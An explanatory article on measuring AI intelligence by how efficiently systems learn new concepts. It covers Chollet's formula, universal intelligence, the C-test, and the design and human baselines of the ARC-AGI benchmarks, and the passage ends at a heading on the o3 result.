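# Testing intelligence by the learning of new concepts rather than by stored knowledge

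## Stored knowledge and the learning of new structures

Tests of new learning present an artificial intelligence (AI) system with a rule, game, language or concept it has not met, and measure how well the system learns and uses it, and from how little experience. Most other AI tests reward what a system already knows. The approach borrows from the psychology of human intelligence. Its main source in AI is François Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), which defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system gains new skills. Chollet published a set of puzzles with the definition, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), and a nonprofit, the ARC Prize Foundation, now maintains its successors.

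A small example shows what separates the two kinds of test. Take an invented operation on strings of letters, with the sign ◇, and three worked cases:

- AB ◇ CD = DCAB
- K ◇ LMN = NMLK
- TUV ◇ W = WTUV

The answer to EF ◇ GHJ is JHGEF, because the rule is to write the second string backwards and then add the first string unchanged. Nobody can recall this answer, so it has to be worked out from the three cases. The second case alone would also fit the rule "join the strings and reverse everything", but that rule wrongly gives WVUT in the third. The third case alone would also fit "swap the strings", but that rule wrongly gives CDAB in the first. A trivia question, such as what year the chess computer Deep Blue beat the champion Garry Kasparov, is different. Anyone who has read the fact can answer 1997 at once, but nothing in the question helps someone who hasn't to work it out.

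A person who solves the ◇ problem has learned a small conceptual structure, a set of linked ideas and rules that supports reasoning about new cases. The rules of a game form such a structure, and so does the notion of angular momentum in physics. The learner can use the structure to answer questions that the examples do not. For instance, the order of the strings matters, since CD ◇ AB gives BACD. The learner can also work backwards to find that AB is the string that produces DCAB when placed before ◇ CD. An empty string on the left turns ◇ into plain reversal, which gives the learner a second operation not shown in the examples.

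Everyday concepts can extend well beyond their literal meanings. In *Why the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus is interesting and important for AI*, Melanie Mitchell gives the example of "on top of", which describes a cat on a television but also applies to social hierarchies and to staying on top of one's work. She quotes the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter: "A concept is a package of analogies." An invented operation has none of these extended meanings, but its designer knows exactly what the rule is and can be fairly sure that no test-taker has seen it.

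A language model is a program that produces text, and its behavior depends on a very large set of numbers called weights. Developers set the weights by training, in which the program predicts pieces of an enormous body of text (the training data) and an automatic procedure adjusts the weights to reduce the errors. The weights normally stay fixed after training, so a model that learns the ◇ rule from a prompt, the text a user gives it, does so without any change to its weights. A reasoning model works through intermediate steps before it answers. An agent acts over many turns, choosing each action after observing the result of the last. A benchmark is a shared set of tasks with a fixed scoring method, so researchers can compare systems.

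### Fluid and crystallized intelligence

In 1943 the psychologist Raymond Cattell drew a similar distinction in people, dividing adult mental capacity into fluid and crystallized ability. Fluid ability is a general capacity to perceive relations between things, new or old. In his account, it grows until adolescence and then slowly declines. Crystallized ability consists of habits of judgment in a particular field that originally developed through fluid ability but no longer depend on it. An adult relies mostly on fluid ability to work out ◇ for the first time, and mostly on crystallized ability to solve a routine equation with school algebra.

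Brown (2016), in *Hebb and Cattell*, traces much of this theory to the psychologist Donald Hebb, who had tested patients after brain surgery. One patient, a 30-year-old man who had had part of his right temporal lobe removed eight years earlier, scored 1.5 standard deviations above average on language tests but below average on several nonverbal tests, one of which he failed completely. Hebb remarked that the man's conversation and his score on the Stanford-Binet, a standard intelligence test, could easily have been taken as proof that his mind was unimpaired. He came to think that a person may need intellectual power to develop a better way of responding, but may keep responding that way after losing some of that power. A test of established abilities can therefore miss a serious loss of intellectual power.

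The best-known attempt to test the fluid side is Raven's Progressive Matrices, which John C. Raven and Lionel Penrose developed in 1936 and Raven published in 1938. Each item shows a geometric design, usually a grid of figures, with one piece missing. The test-taker works out how the figures change across the grid and picks the missing piece from six or eight candidates. The standard form has 60 items, which get harder within each set of twelve, and none requires reading or writing. By 1998, however, the matrices had become so familiar to the public that the publishers issued parallel versions with new items.

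Prior preparation is a bigger problem when testing machines than when testing people. Testers assume that people have not practiced for an intelligence test, but they cannot assume that programmers have not prepared a program for one. Chollet describes ANALOGY, a 1960s program that solved geometric analogies like those in intelligence tests. Its author, Evans, had solved the abstract form of the problem himself and written the solution into the code, so the program's score reflected his reasoning.

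### How skill can be bought

Chollet built a general argument on such cases, and chess is the clearest example. No one is born knowing chess, so a strong human player must have learned it using abilities that are useful for much else. Strength at chess is therefore fair evidence of those abilities in a person. It is not in Deep Blue, because its engineers supplied the method of play, and neither the program nor what they learned by building it carried over to anything except similar board games. Chollet says developers can "buy" skill, in this case by building in priors, the knowledge a system has before it sees any of a task.

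Large amounts of training data can also produce skill. OpenAI Five, a program for the video game Dota 2, trained on 45,000 years of play and beat top human players. Once the public could play against it, players who were not champions took only days to find strategies that reliably beat it. It had also learned only a reduced version of the game, with 16 of the more than 100 characters.

Chollet's thought experiment about a lookup table shows how a program can become more skilled without getting better at generalizing. Suppose a program stores many game situations, each with a good move. When a new situation comes up, the program finds the most similar stored one and copies its move. The measure of similarity never changes, so the program never gets better at handling unfamiliar situations. Yet its play improves with every situation added, and it can become arbitrarily strong at any game that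 can generate unlimited data.

A high score alone therefore does not show how a system acquired its skill. Two systems may tie on a test when one learned the task from ten examples and the other from ten million. Adding more tasks does not solve this problem if the developers know all of them in advance, because they can prepare the system for each one separately. A test of general ability has to fix, or at least account for, what the taker brings to it and how much experience the taker gets, and then measure what the taker gains. Chollet expresses this requirement as a formula later in the same work. The tasks must also be new to both the system and its developers; otherwise the developers may solve them instead of the system, as Evans did. Greg Kamradt, the president of the ARC Prize Foundation, said in Scientific American's *AI's Achilles Heel* that such a puzzle "teaches you a mini skill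 in the question", which the taker then has to demonstrate.

The argument is sound, but it shows only that a high score is compatible with poor learning, and people sometimes conclude more from it. It takes a different test to find out whether a particular high scorer learns poorly.

### Learning under constraint

Researchers use learning "under constraint" to mean learning with limits on the resources a system may use. Each limit makes one way of gaining skill harder. A system given three examples of ◇ has to guess the rule, while a system given a table of every pair of short strings would only have to search it. If a system learns by acting, the designers can limit or count its actions. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes the newest ARC test, which puts the player into an unfamiliar game without instructions and counts the moves, so that blind trial and error lowers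 the score.

A time limit can still allow a program far more steps than a person would have the patience for. In an early preview of ARC-AGI-3, according to *Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks* (2025), the organizers capped each run at eight hours and ten steps a second, shared among three games, which allowed up to 96,000 steps in a single game. To account for computing, ARC Prize's *Leaderboard* plots scores against the cost per task. To limit prior knowledge, the designers restrict their tasks to core knowledge, a small set of notions they assume every human has, such as objects, counting, simple geometry and goals. The games contain no letters, numbers or conventions such as green for "go".

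Whether a model or a human does better on a test can depend on which resources the test limits. ARC-AGI-3 counts moves in the game but not the reasoning between them, so a model can reason at length without hurting its score. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that OpenAI's model, at its highest reasoning setting, needed fewer moves than the median human on 96% of levels. The test run at that setting cost about $17,300, which would have paid for nearly a thousand completed games at the rates ARC Prize paid its human testers. No single number captures both how little experience the model needed in the game and how much computing it used.

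### Whether knowledge and learning can be separated

Some critics doubt that a pure learning ability exists, since people use old ideas to learn new ones. The ◇ example supports them, because a solver needs to know what a letter is, what an equals sign means and what "backwards" means. Someone without the idea of reversal would have to invent it from three cases. Cattell himself wrote, in a passage that Brown reproduces, that intelligence tests at every age measure "the combined resultants of fluid and crystallized ability".

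Evidence from AI supports the same conclusion. *ARC-AGI-3* observes that reasoning models can automate work in fields where the underlying model has enough knowledge and answers can be checked exactly. It infers that machine reasoning is tied to knowledge, unlike human reasoning, which it says is not bound by knowledge of a field. The contrast seems overdrawn, since a physicist reasons better about a spinning top than a lawyer does, largely because the physicist knows more about the subject.

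A test can control for knowledge without removing it. Cattell and his colleagues took this approach, modeling a test score as a sum of parts, with separate terms for general ability, for how close a person's upbringing was to the culture of the test, and for practice at taking tests. They then compared American-born and immigrant children on four tests and ranked the tests by how much cultural background affected the scores. The Arthur Performance Test was the least affected, followed by Cattell's own "culture-free" test, a revision of the Binet test, and an arithmetic test.

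The reply works less well for AI. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) quotes Chollet, who says a fair test should assume only core knowledge and "should not involve any acquired knowledge outside of these priors". A designer can make a puzzle that requires only knowledge of objects and counting, but cannot stop a model from using everything else it absorbed in training, perhaps including thousands of similar puzzles. The most designers can do is keep their tasks unlike anything in the training data.

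### Whether skill on familiar tasks predicts skill on new ones

A more practical objection is that users care about a system's skill, however it was acquired. A hospital that buys software to read X-rays wants correct readings and does not care whether the software can learn an invented game. Chollet accepts this objection when the system's only purpose is to perform the task exactly as specified. But people also want systems that can handle situations nobody planned for, and he argues that skill on known tasks is a poor guide to that ability.

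Several results support him. *LLMs are not stochastic parrots* (2026) reports that models with strong records elsewhere struggled with tasks in constructed languages. One was GPT-4, now an old model, which had scored 86.4% on a broad test of academic knowledge and 92.0% on school mathematics problems. The gap persisted in much stronger systems. In March 2026 the leading models scored below 1% on ARC-AGI-3, although people could solve every game in it. By July, according to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol had solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a longstanding open problem in mathematics, but it scored 7.8% on the games.

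But part of that failure came from the test conditions. OpenAI found that the harness, the software that connects the model to the game, discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest moves as the record grew. When the company let the model keep its reasoning and summarize long histories, its score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI estimated the average human tester's score at 48%. A later model, GPT-6 Astra, scored 62.7% in ARC Prize's standard harness and 99.9% in one that preserved its reasoning. Within the year, the benchmark no longer separated stored skill from new learning as it had seemed to.

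Scores on different benchmarks are also more correlated than one would expect from the reply. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, found a median rank correlation of 0.68 between benchmarks in different categories and 0.79 between those in the same category, where 1 would mean that two benchmarks rank the models identically. Epoch AI warns that comparisons across several years inflate these correlations, because newer models beat older ones at almost everything. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, measured that effect on a public leaderboard of twelve benchmarks, including four proxies for paid work or tool use. One factor dominated the scores, and release date accounted for about half of that factor's variation. The four proxies did not form a separate group. Several factors predicted scores on a withheld benchmark slightly better than one factor, but only under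 some statistical methods.

These correlations all hold among tasks that developers know about and can prepare for, so they don't establish how well such scores predict performance on an unfamiliar task. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* sets out two explanations that fit the data about equally well. Models may have one deep ability that raises every score, or developers may invest in many unrelated abilities at once because customers want them all. In the second case, nothing guarantees success on a task that no developer has targeted. The evidence so far supports the claim that a model can look far better on familiar tasks than on new ones, sometimes for months, but not the broader claim that familiar skills predict new ones poorly. Epoch AI suggests checking whether scores on an unusual, uncontaminated benchmark follow the general trend, but outsiders do not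 know what a model saw in training, so they cannot tell which tasks would be unusual for it.

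## A formula for learning efficiency

To turn his definition of intelligence into a formula, Chollet needed a single unit for the knowledge built into a system, the knowledge it learns from examples and the knowledge a task requires. He took the unit from algorithmic information theory, a branch of mathematics from the 1960s that measures information by the length of computer programs.

### Measuring knowledge in bits

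The algorithmic complexity, or Kolmogorov complexity, of a string of symbols is the length of the shortest program that prints it. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter's *Universal Intelligence* (2007) gives the example of a string of a trillion zeros, which has low complexity because a short program can print a zero over and over. A long record of coin flips nearly always has high complexity, because no program much shorter than the record can print it.

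Relative complexity is the length of the shortest program that produces one string when given another. A program for the ◇ rule has to reverse one string and attach another to it. Someone who already has a program for reversing strings only needs to write the attaching part, so the rule's complexity relative to that program is lower. Programs are themselves strings, so the same measure shows how much of one program is already present in another. Below, H(X) is the complexity of X, and H(X | Y) is the complexity of X relative to Y.

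### The terms of the formula

In Chollet's framework, a task presents situations, scores the responses and gives feedback. If the task is chess, a board position is a situation. The intelligent system writes a "skill program" that responds to situations in its place. If researchers train a neural network to play one game, the training procedure is the intelligent system and the finished network is the skill program. Chollet separates the two because he thinks researchers often attribute the intelligence of the process to the program it produces.

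During training, the system goes through a curriculum, which is a sequence of situations, responses and feedback. The skill program is then frozen and tested on new situations. The program's skill is its average score over all possible evaluations, and the evaluator counts the task as solved when that skill reaches the skill threshold, θ. The scope is the set of tasks the measure covers.

The other terms compare what the system has or receives with Sol, the shortest program that reaches the threshold. Generalization difficulty is the share of Sol that is still missing after training, for someone who holds TrainSol, the shortest program that would have done perfectly on the training situations:

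GD = H(Sol | TrainSol) / H(Sol)

If TrainSol also works in the evaluation, the difficulty is zero. (Chollet's prose describes GD as the fraction that TrainSol explains, but his formula gives the fraction it leaves unexplained.) Chollet illustrates the idea with labeled points on a line. In the training data, −0.75 is false and 0.15 is true. One of the shortest rules that fits is "true if greater than zero", but it fails on the next point, −0.1, which is true. A longer program that stores both points and copies the label of the nearer one gets it right. The simplest rule that fits the training data can therefore leave out information needed for later cases.

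Chollet's final version of the term also gives away the system's initial state for free, so anything useful that the developers built in lowers the difficulty:

GD = H(Sol | TrainSol, initial system) / H(Sol)

Priors are the share of Sol that the initial system already contains:

P = [H(Sol) − H(Sol | initial system)] / H(Sol)

Only relevant knowledge counts. A chess program that also stores an encyclopedia of birds pays almost no penalty for the birds.

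Experience is the relevant new information that the system receives in training. At each step, Chollet asks how many bits of the solution a perfect learner in the system's position could have gained from the new data. He adds up the steps and divides by the length of the solution:

E = Σ [H(Sol | system) − H(Sol | system, new data)] / H(Sol)

Suppose a fast learner gets everything it needs from the first ten steps of a set of lessons, while a slow learner needs all 100. If both complete all 100 steps, only the first ten count toward the fast learner's experience, but all of them count toward the slow learner's.

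The full formula combines these terms:

Intelligence = average over tasks in the scope of { ω · θ · Σ p(C) · GD / (P + E) }

The weight ω is the value that the evaluator places on solving the task, and θ is the skill threshold the system must reach. The sum runs over every curriculum C that brings the system to that threshold, and p(C) is the probability of that curriculum. A system that learns the task in half of its training runs therefore gets about half the credit. The fraction at the end is larger for tasks that demand more generalization, and smaller the more relevant information the system had in total. A second version replaces the threshold with the highest skill the system can reach.

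### A worked example

Suppose the shortest solution to a task takes 100 bits. System A starts with 10 of them and gains 30 from experience, while system B starts with 60 and gains 30. Both solve the task, so they would score the same on a test of skill. Let the generalization difficulty be 0.8 for both. The ratio is 0.8 / (0.1 + 0.3) = 2.0 for A and 0.8 / (0.6 + 0.3) = 0.89 for B. By this measure A is more than twice as intelligent, because it reached the same skill with less than half the information.

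Using 0.8 for both systems is a simplification, because difficulty in Chollet's final definition depends on the system. B starts with 60 of the 100 bits, so it lacks at most 40 and its difficulty cannot exceed 0.4. Its ratio is therefore at most 0.4 / 0.9, or 0.44. A starts without 90 of the bits, so its difficulty can still be 0.8. B's initial knowledge lowers its ratio twice, by reducing the numerator and by increasing the denominator. A system that starts with the whole solution scores zero.

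Both systems solved the task without receiving all 100 bits. The formula allows this because a system can reach the threshold with a program other than the shortest, or guess part of the answer. A deterministic system that finds the shortest program must have drawn essentially all 100 bits from its priors and experience, so its denominator cannot be much below 1.

### Universal intelligence

Legg and Hutter had used the same mathematics for a different purpose. They summarized existing definitions of intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. In their model, an agent sends actions to an environment, which returns observations and a numerical reward. One of their examples is a game in which the player guesses how many heads will come up when two coins land, and keeps the coins if the guess is right. With fair coins, the best strategy is always to guess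 one. An agent's value V in an environment is the total reward it can expect there, which the definition caps at 1. Universal intelligence adds up these values over every environment that a computer could simulate:

Universal intelligence = Σ 2^(−K) · V

K is the algorithmic complexity of the environment, so each additional bit of complexity halves the environment's weight. Deep Blue gets a very low score because it can only play chess, a single complex environment with a tiny weight. A simple program that keeps a table of which actions brought rewards does better, because it can exploit basic regularities in many environments.

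The measure scores an agent by the rewards it earns, regardless of how it came by its ability. Quick learners have some advantage, because a slow learner misses rewards along the way, but an agent whose designers had stored good strategies for all the simplest environments would get full credit for them. Legg and Hutter also leave computing resources out of the definition. They argue that nobody would call a rat with human-level abilities more intelligent than a human just because its brain was smaller.

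They favor simple environments to reward Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the evidence. A polynomial that fits the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 can give 58 as the next number, but the expected answer on an intelligence test is 10. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports considering many environments but rejects this appeal to Occam's razor.

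In Chollet's formula, by contrast, a task has zero generalization difficulty and adds nothing to the score when the simplest program that fits the examples also handles the new cases. That applies to the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8, and probably to the ◇ puzzle, since its rule is likely to be the shortest program that fits the three cases. Chollet accepts the principle because he does not regard fitting the simplest curve to known data as intelligence. The result is still odd for a measure of learning from few examples, since finding the simplest rule can be the hard part.

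### Tests graded by complexity

José Hernández-Orallo had already built a working test based on algorithmic complexity in the late 1990s. In his C-test, the test-taker supplies the missing letter in a sequence. The sequence a, d, g, j has complexity 9 and continues with m. The sequence a, a, z, c, y, e, x has complexity 12 and continues with g, because it interleaves a, z, y, x with a, c, e, g. He used Leonid Levin's variant of complexity, which he could compute because it combines a program's length with the logarithm of its running time, ruling out very short programs that run almost forever.

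The score adds up the share of correct answers at each level of complexity, and the tester may give harder levels more weight. Hernández-Orallo (2014) reports in *A note about the generalisation of the C-tests* that people's performance correlated with the calculated difficulty of the items and with their IQ test results. Most formal definitions of intelligence have weaker evidence behind them. But the C-test measures only one kind of reasoning. The taker has nothing to act on, and a program would get full marks if its author had written in the patterns beforehand.

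Hernández-Orallo objects that universal intelligence gives easy problems the most weight, although an evaluator would normally want hard problems to count at least as much. He also distinguishes an environment's complexity from its difficulty. A very complex environment can be easy, and Legg and Hutter themselves describe one that gives the maximum reward whatever the agent does. Hernández-Orallo would grade a task's difficulty by the complexity of an acceptable solution, and the terms in Chollet's formula also refer to the solution.

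Other researchers tried to make universal intelligence testable. In *Measuring universal intelligence*, Hernández-Orallo and Dowe worked toward an "anytime" test, which an examiner could stop at any point and still get a result. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) argues that the original measure is only a theoretical definition and cannot evaluate real agents directly, so it proposes an approximation.

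### Adaptation with limited resources

Michael Timothy Bennett, in *What the F*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?* (2025), starts from Pei Wang's definition of intelligence as adaptation with limited resources. Bennett considers one system more adaptable than another if it completes every task the other completes and some that the other does not. A task includes the system's body and surroundings as well as its goal, and the measure covers how much data and energy the system needs to adapt. *Intelligence as Useful Structure* (2026) also includes limits on energy, time and memory in its definition.

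Bennett argues that nobody can score software by itself, because its success also depends on the hardware that runs it and the environment in which the result is judged. He applies this criticism to Chollet and to Legg and Hutter, and says they also equate simplicity with generality. The second criticism fits Legg and Hutter better. Chollet includes a difficulty term because the simplest program that fits the training data may fail later, and Bennett's results support this point. In experiments with binary arithmetic, choosing the least restrictive rule that met the requirements improved the rate of generalization by 110% to 500% over choosing the simplest rule.

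Under Bennett's comparison, neither of two systems is more adaptable if each completes a task that the other cannot. Most real pairs of systems are probably like that, so the comparison cannot rank them.

| Definition | What it counts | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Chollet | Skill on a chosen scope of tasks, relative to priors and experience | Computing, time and energy |
| Legg and Hutter | Reward in all computable environments, with the most weight on simple ones | Priors, computing and energy |
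| Hernández-Orallo (C-test) | Correct answers to letter sequences, graded by complexity | Priors, practice and interaction |
| Bennett | The set of tasks completed with limited data and energy | A ranking of systems with different strengths |

### Whether anyone can compute the score

No program can calculate algorithmic complexity for every string. Gurevich (2024), in *On a measure of intelligence*, points out that no program can even estimate it to within a fixed margin of error.

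Complexity also depends on the programming language. Switching languages changes it by no more than a constant, which theorists usually ignore, but Gurevich shows that the constant can greatly change a ratio. Suppose the missing part of a solution takes 1 bit and the whole solution takes 100, so generalization difficulty is 0.01. In a language that adds a million bits to both, the difficulty rises to almost 1. If a new language added only 100 bits to every complexity in the worked example, A's ratio would rise from 2.0 to 4.5 and B's from 0.89 to 2.0. A would keep its lead, but the scores would be meaningful only if the language were stated. A language that suited one task could also change how much that task counted in the average.

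Gurevich grants that evaluators could agree on one language with little built-in information, but he concludes that the mathematics is more an inspiration for Chollet than a foundation. Chollet's claims are modest enough to hold despite this criticism. He says he is not offering the one true definition, and he suggests that researchers use a computable approximation as a target.

In *Towards A Measure of General Machine Intelligence*, Venkatasubramanian, Kar and colleagues (2021) tried to build a formula for learning efficiency. They had language models write programs as diagrams of connected steps, and they measured generalization difficulty by how much a correct program differed from the most similar one in the training set. The formula's denominator included experience, which depended on the computing power and time used in training. They tested four models after training each on 640 to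 10,240 examples from 16 kinds of task.

Anyone could calculate the resulting score, but it depended on the researchers' choice of language and distance measure, and on several constants they set by looking at trends in their experiments. The test tasks were also very close to the training tasks, at an average distance of 0.09 on a scale from 0 to 1. Most seriously, the researchers treated priors as a constant. All four models had learned from large bodies of text before the experiment began, so the score did not account for much of what Chollet wanted to control for.

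### Choosing the scope and the threshold

Anyone using the formula must choose which tasks belong in the scope and how much each counts. Chollet argues that every measure of intelligence needs such a choice. He cites the "no free lunch" theorem, under which any two problem-solving methods do equally well when averaged over every possible problem. A method can therefore be good at only some kinds of problem, and the same is true of people. They easily find nearly the shortest route through a small set of points, but do badly when asked for the longest. He compares intelligence to physical fitness, which helps a person run, swim and climb but not survive on Venus. He therefore takes human tasks as the scope and human innate knowledge as the fair starting point, though he acknowledges that psychologists have not settled exactly what that knowledge is.

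Legg and Hutter hoped to avoid a human-centered choice by including every computable environment. But they concede that the ranking of agents can change with the reference machine, the imaginary computer used to define complexity. Hernández-Orallo goes further, saying that a suitable choice of machine can produce virtually any measure of performance. Chollet's choice at least makes the preference explicit.

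The choice of threshold also matters. In *On the universal definition of intelligence*, Chen (2026) imagines one student who learns quickly but slows down after mastering 90% of the material, and another who starts slowly but is faster after that point, and asks which is more intelligent. Chollet's formula can be used to compare them only at a stated threshold, and the answer may differ between 80% and 99%. Chen also criticizes the definition for assuming unlimited data and computing power, but he misreads it, since the formula penalizes a system for the data it needs.

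Gurevich also put the definition to Leslie Valiant, a computer scientist and Turing Award winner, who asked what real-world phenomenon the model corresponds to. Chollet's reply, in effect, is that the definition should be useful for research. Experiments would then have to show whether systems with high scores also do well at other things, which Chollet says nobody had yet established for ARC.

### Computing cost and the priors of large models

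Two systems with the same priors and experience get the same score even if one finds the solution in a second and the other searches for a year. Chollet lists computing, time, energy and risk as other kinds of efficiency that researchers could add to the formula, and says he left them out because information efficiency was the most useful focus for AI research at the time. The omission matters more now that developers can get better answers by letting a model reason for longer.

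The formula is harder to apply to language models, because calculating a model's priors for a task requires knowing how much of the shortest solution its weights already contain. Nobody can compute that for a model trained on much of the internet. Knowing the size of the training data does not help, since the formula counts only the part relevant to the task.

Chollet avoids the calculation because he considers it generally impractical to quantify prior knowledge in full. He recommends comparing only systems with similar priors, and in 2019 he advised against using such a test on AI systems with more extensive priors than the test assumes. That advice would exclude every large language model, yet the foundation that maintains ARC now ranks these models on its public leaderboard. Their scores can still show whether a model solves unfamiliar puzzles, but they don't measure learning efficiency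 as Chollet's formula defines it.

### What remains of the formula in actual scores

The first ARC test scored a system by the percentage of tasks it solved, with no partial credit, rather than by the formula. The ideas behind the formula still shaped the test's design. Every taker got the same few examples of each task, which held experience on the task constant. The designers listed the priors they assumed and wrote evaluation tasks that developers had not seen. The test did not measure generalization difficulty, which Chollet names as a weakness. He hoped to estimate it from how well people did on each task, and then to check those estimates against an approximation of the formula's term for it.

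He also proposed scores closer to the definition. A test taker could request new examples of a puzzle, get feedback on each answer and continue until it was reliably right. Its score would depend on how much feedback it needed. For games, he suggested that developers train a system on one game and that an independent examiner then measure how much experience it needed to master unseen variants. Relative Human Action Efficiency (RHAE), the ARC-AGI-3 score that compares an agent's number of actions with a human baseline, comes closest to these proposals, though it has no term for priors.

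## Inferring a rule from a few examples: ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2

Chollet's original ARC puzzles, now called ARC-AGI-1, and the harder set from March 2025, ARC-AGI-2, share one format. In each puzzle, or task, the test-taker sees a few pairs of colored grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of every pair into the second, and applies that rule to a new grid. The tasks are much like the ◇ problem, with pictures instead of letters.

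### The task format

A grid is a rectangle of colored cells. *ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2025) describes grids with up to 30 cells on a side and up to ten colors, and two to five example pairs in a typical task. A program receives ten different symbols instead of colors. After the examples, the test-taker gets a test input grid and has to supply its output. Some tasks have more than one test input.

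The test-taker builds the whole output grid, starting with its height and width, rather than picking an answer from a list as in Raven's matrices, and a single wrong cell makes the answer wrong (Pfister and Jud, 2025, *Understanding and Benchmarking Artificial Intelligence*). Blind guessing is hopeless because there are 10^100 ways to color a 10-by-10 grid. Chollet originally allowed three attempts at each test input, in case a task was slightly ambiguous or the test-taker made a mistake filling in cells. The limit is now two (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2025, *ARC Prize 2024*).

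ARC-AGI-1 has 400 easy training tasks and 400 harder evaluation tasks that anyone can download. The foundation holds back another 200. Half are the private set, which it uses only to test programs running offline, and half are the semi-private set, which it sends to commercial models during testing. ARC-AGI-2 has 1,000 training tasks and three evaluation sets of 120 tasks each. Unless noted otherwise, the model scores below come from the semi-private sets.

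### One task from first look to answer

In the public ARC-AGI-2 task e3721c99, the number of holes in a shape determines its color. A simplified version might go as follows.

The first example input has two rectangles along the top. The left one is red and has one hole, and the right one is blue and has two holes. Below them are two irregular gray shapes. In the output, the left gray shape has turned red and the right one blue, and nothing else has changed. A hasty solver concludes that each gray shape takes the color of the rectangle above it.

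The second example has a green rectangle with three holes on the left and a yellow one with one hole on the right. The left gray shape turns yellow and the right one green, so the hasty rule is wrong. The left shape has one hole, like the yellow rectangle, and the right shape has three, like the green one. The holes also match in the first example, so the rule is that each gray shape takes the color of the rectangle with the same number of holes. One hole meant red in the first example and yellow in the second, so each grid's rectangles are a key for that grid only.

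The test input has three colored rectangles: a blue one with three holes, a red one with two holes and a green one with a single hole. Its four gray shapes have two, one, three and one holes, so the solver colors them red, green, blue and green, and copies every other cell unchanged.

This takes very little knowledge. The solver has to see a patch of touching cells as one object, recognize it as the same object after it changes color, tell an enclosed hole from a dent in the edge, and count to three. Yet the key is probably easier to spot for people who have used map legends, which they had to learn about. AI systems of early 2025 missed the key. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) reports that they checked for symmetry, tried mirroring and other transformations, and identified which elements were connected, but did not treat the symbols as standing for anything.

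### Core knowledge and the design rules

Chollet lists four groups of core knowledge for the tasks:

- Objects: cells form objects by touching or by sharing a color, objects persist when noise or another object partly hides them, and one object can affect another by contact.
- Goals: some pairs look like the start and end of a purposeful process, such as a line that turns at obstacles on its way to a target.
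- Numbers: counting, comparing, sorting, and simple addition and subtraction, with quantities up to about ten.
- Geometry and topology: lines, rectangles, symmetry, rotation, scaling, copying, and being inside or outside something.

Pfister and Jud object that the list of core knowledge is incomplete. Several tasks use the logical operations "and", "or" and "not", and some use multiplication, none of which are on the list. If multiplication counted as core knowledge because it is repeated addition, then by the same reasoning division and then prime numbers would count too. Still, the list makes ARC's assumptions more explicit than those of most AI tests.

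The designers also follow three rules: every task has its own logic, so that nobody can prepare for it; no task needs language or facts about the world; and people without special training must be able to solve every task. People write most of the tasks by hand, because if a program generated them, developers could reverse-engineer it and solve the whole test at once. For ARC-AGI-2, reviewers compared the candidate tasks side by side and treated two as duplicates if one program would probably solve both.

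Evidence that people could do the ARC-AGI-1 tasks was limited. Two people tried the original private tasks and scored 97% and 98%, but they were not a random sample. An independent study of 1,729 online workers found average scores of 76% on the training tasks and 64% on the public evaluation tasks.

### What ARC-AGI-2 changed

ARC-AGI-1 was vulnerable to brute force. In the first competition, in 2020, the best entry solved about 20% of the private tasks, but all the entries together solved 49%. Most of the successful programs tried combinations of ready-made grid operations until one fitted the examples. This works when solutions are short, because a program with 100 operations has 10,000 two-step combinations to try but a trillion six-step ones. According to *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), most ARC-AGI-1 tasks take only one or two steps of reasoning.

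The designers of ARC-AGI-2 kept the format and made the solutions longer. They also removed tasks that had fallen to brute-force search, as Epoch AI's *ARC-AGI-2* notes. Chollet and colleagues describe four demands that the new tasks make:

- Several rules at once. In one task, the solver crops the grid to a framed area, resizes the colored objects and fits each into the hole of the same shape.
- Steps that depend on earlier steps. In another, the solver places objects one after another, and each object's position depends on where the last one went.
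- Rules that depend on context. A solver may have to stack shapes at one side of the grid, with the color of their outlines determining which side.
- Symbols whose meaning is set within the task, like the rectangles with holes.

The program that won the 2020 competition scores 17.0% on ARC-AGI-1 and 1.6% on ARC-AGI-2, so the changes stopped simple search. But the scores of reasoning models fell just as steeply at first. The new tasks were harder for every kind of system, so the drop alone does not show that they target brute force in particular.

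### The human study

The foundation tried out candidate tasks on volunteers in three rounds between November 2024 and May 2025. Participants sat at computers in a conference room, at most 34 at a time. They received $115 to $150 for a 90-minute session and another $5 for each task they solved. In total, 407 people made 13,405 attempts at 1,848 test inputs and got 8,277 right, or 62%. The median attempt took 2.3 minutes. (*ARC-AGI-3* later gave a figure of about 300 seconds per task, nearly twice the 2.7-minute average in the original report.)

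ARC-AGI-2 includes only tasks for which at least two people solved one or more test inputs within two attempts. The foundation then sorted the tasks so that average human accuracy on the three evaluation sets differed by no more than one percentage point. Participants' performance was not clearly related to their occupation, programming skill or mathematical background. Chollet and colleagues take this as a sign that the tasks measure general problem-solving, though the evidence relies on what participants reported about themselves.

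Two different measures of human performance on ARC-AGI-2 have confused people. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that a human panel solved 100% of the tasks at about $17 each. eWeek's *New AI Benchmark ARC-AGI-2 ‘Significantly Raises the Bar for AI’* gave the panel's average as 60%, at the same cost. A forum post, *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)*, explains that 100% means every task had at least two solvers among the nine or ten people who typically tried it. As far as its author knows, no single person has solved them all. An average of about 4.8 people solved each semi-private task, which puts the average participant's score at roughly 53% or lower.

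The post suggests that the figure may be so low because the tasks are hard, or because some have several equally good answers, only one of which counts. It also predicted that no system would ever pass 95%. According to ARC Prize's *Results*, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 scored 95.8% in November 2026. Ambiguity therefore cannot explain much of the human failure rate, except perhaps in tasks with exactly two good answers, where two attempts can cover both. The payment scheme may have contributed. Sessions had a fixed length and participants received a bonus for each solution, so they earned more by skipping a hard task than by persisting with it.

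### The o3 result of December 2024

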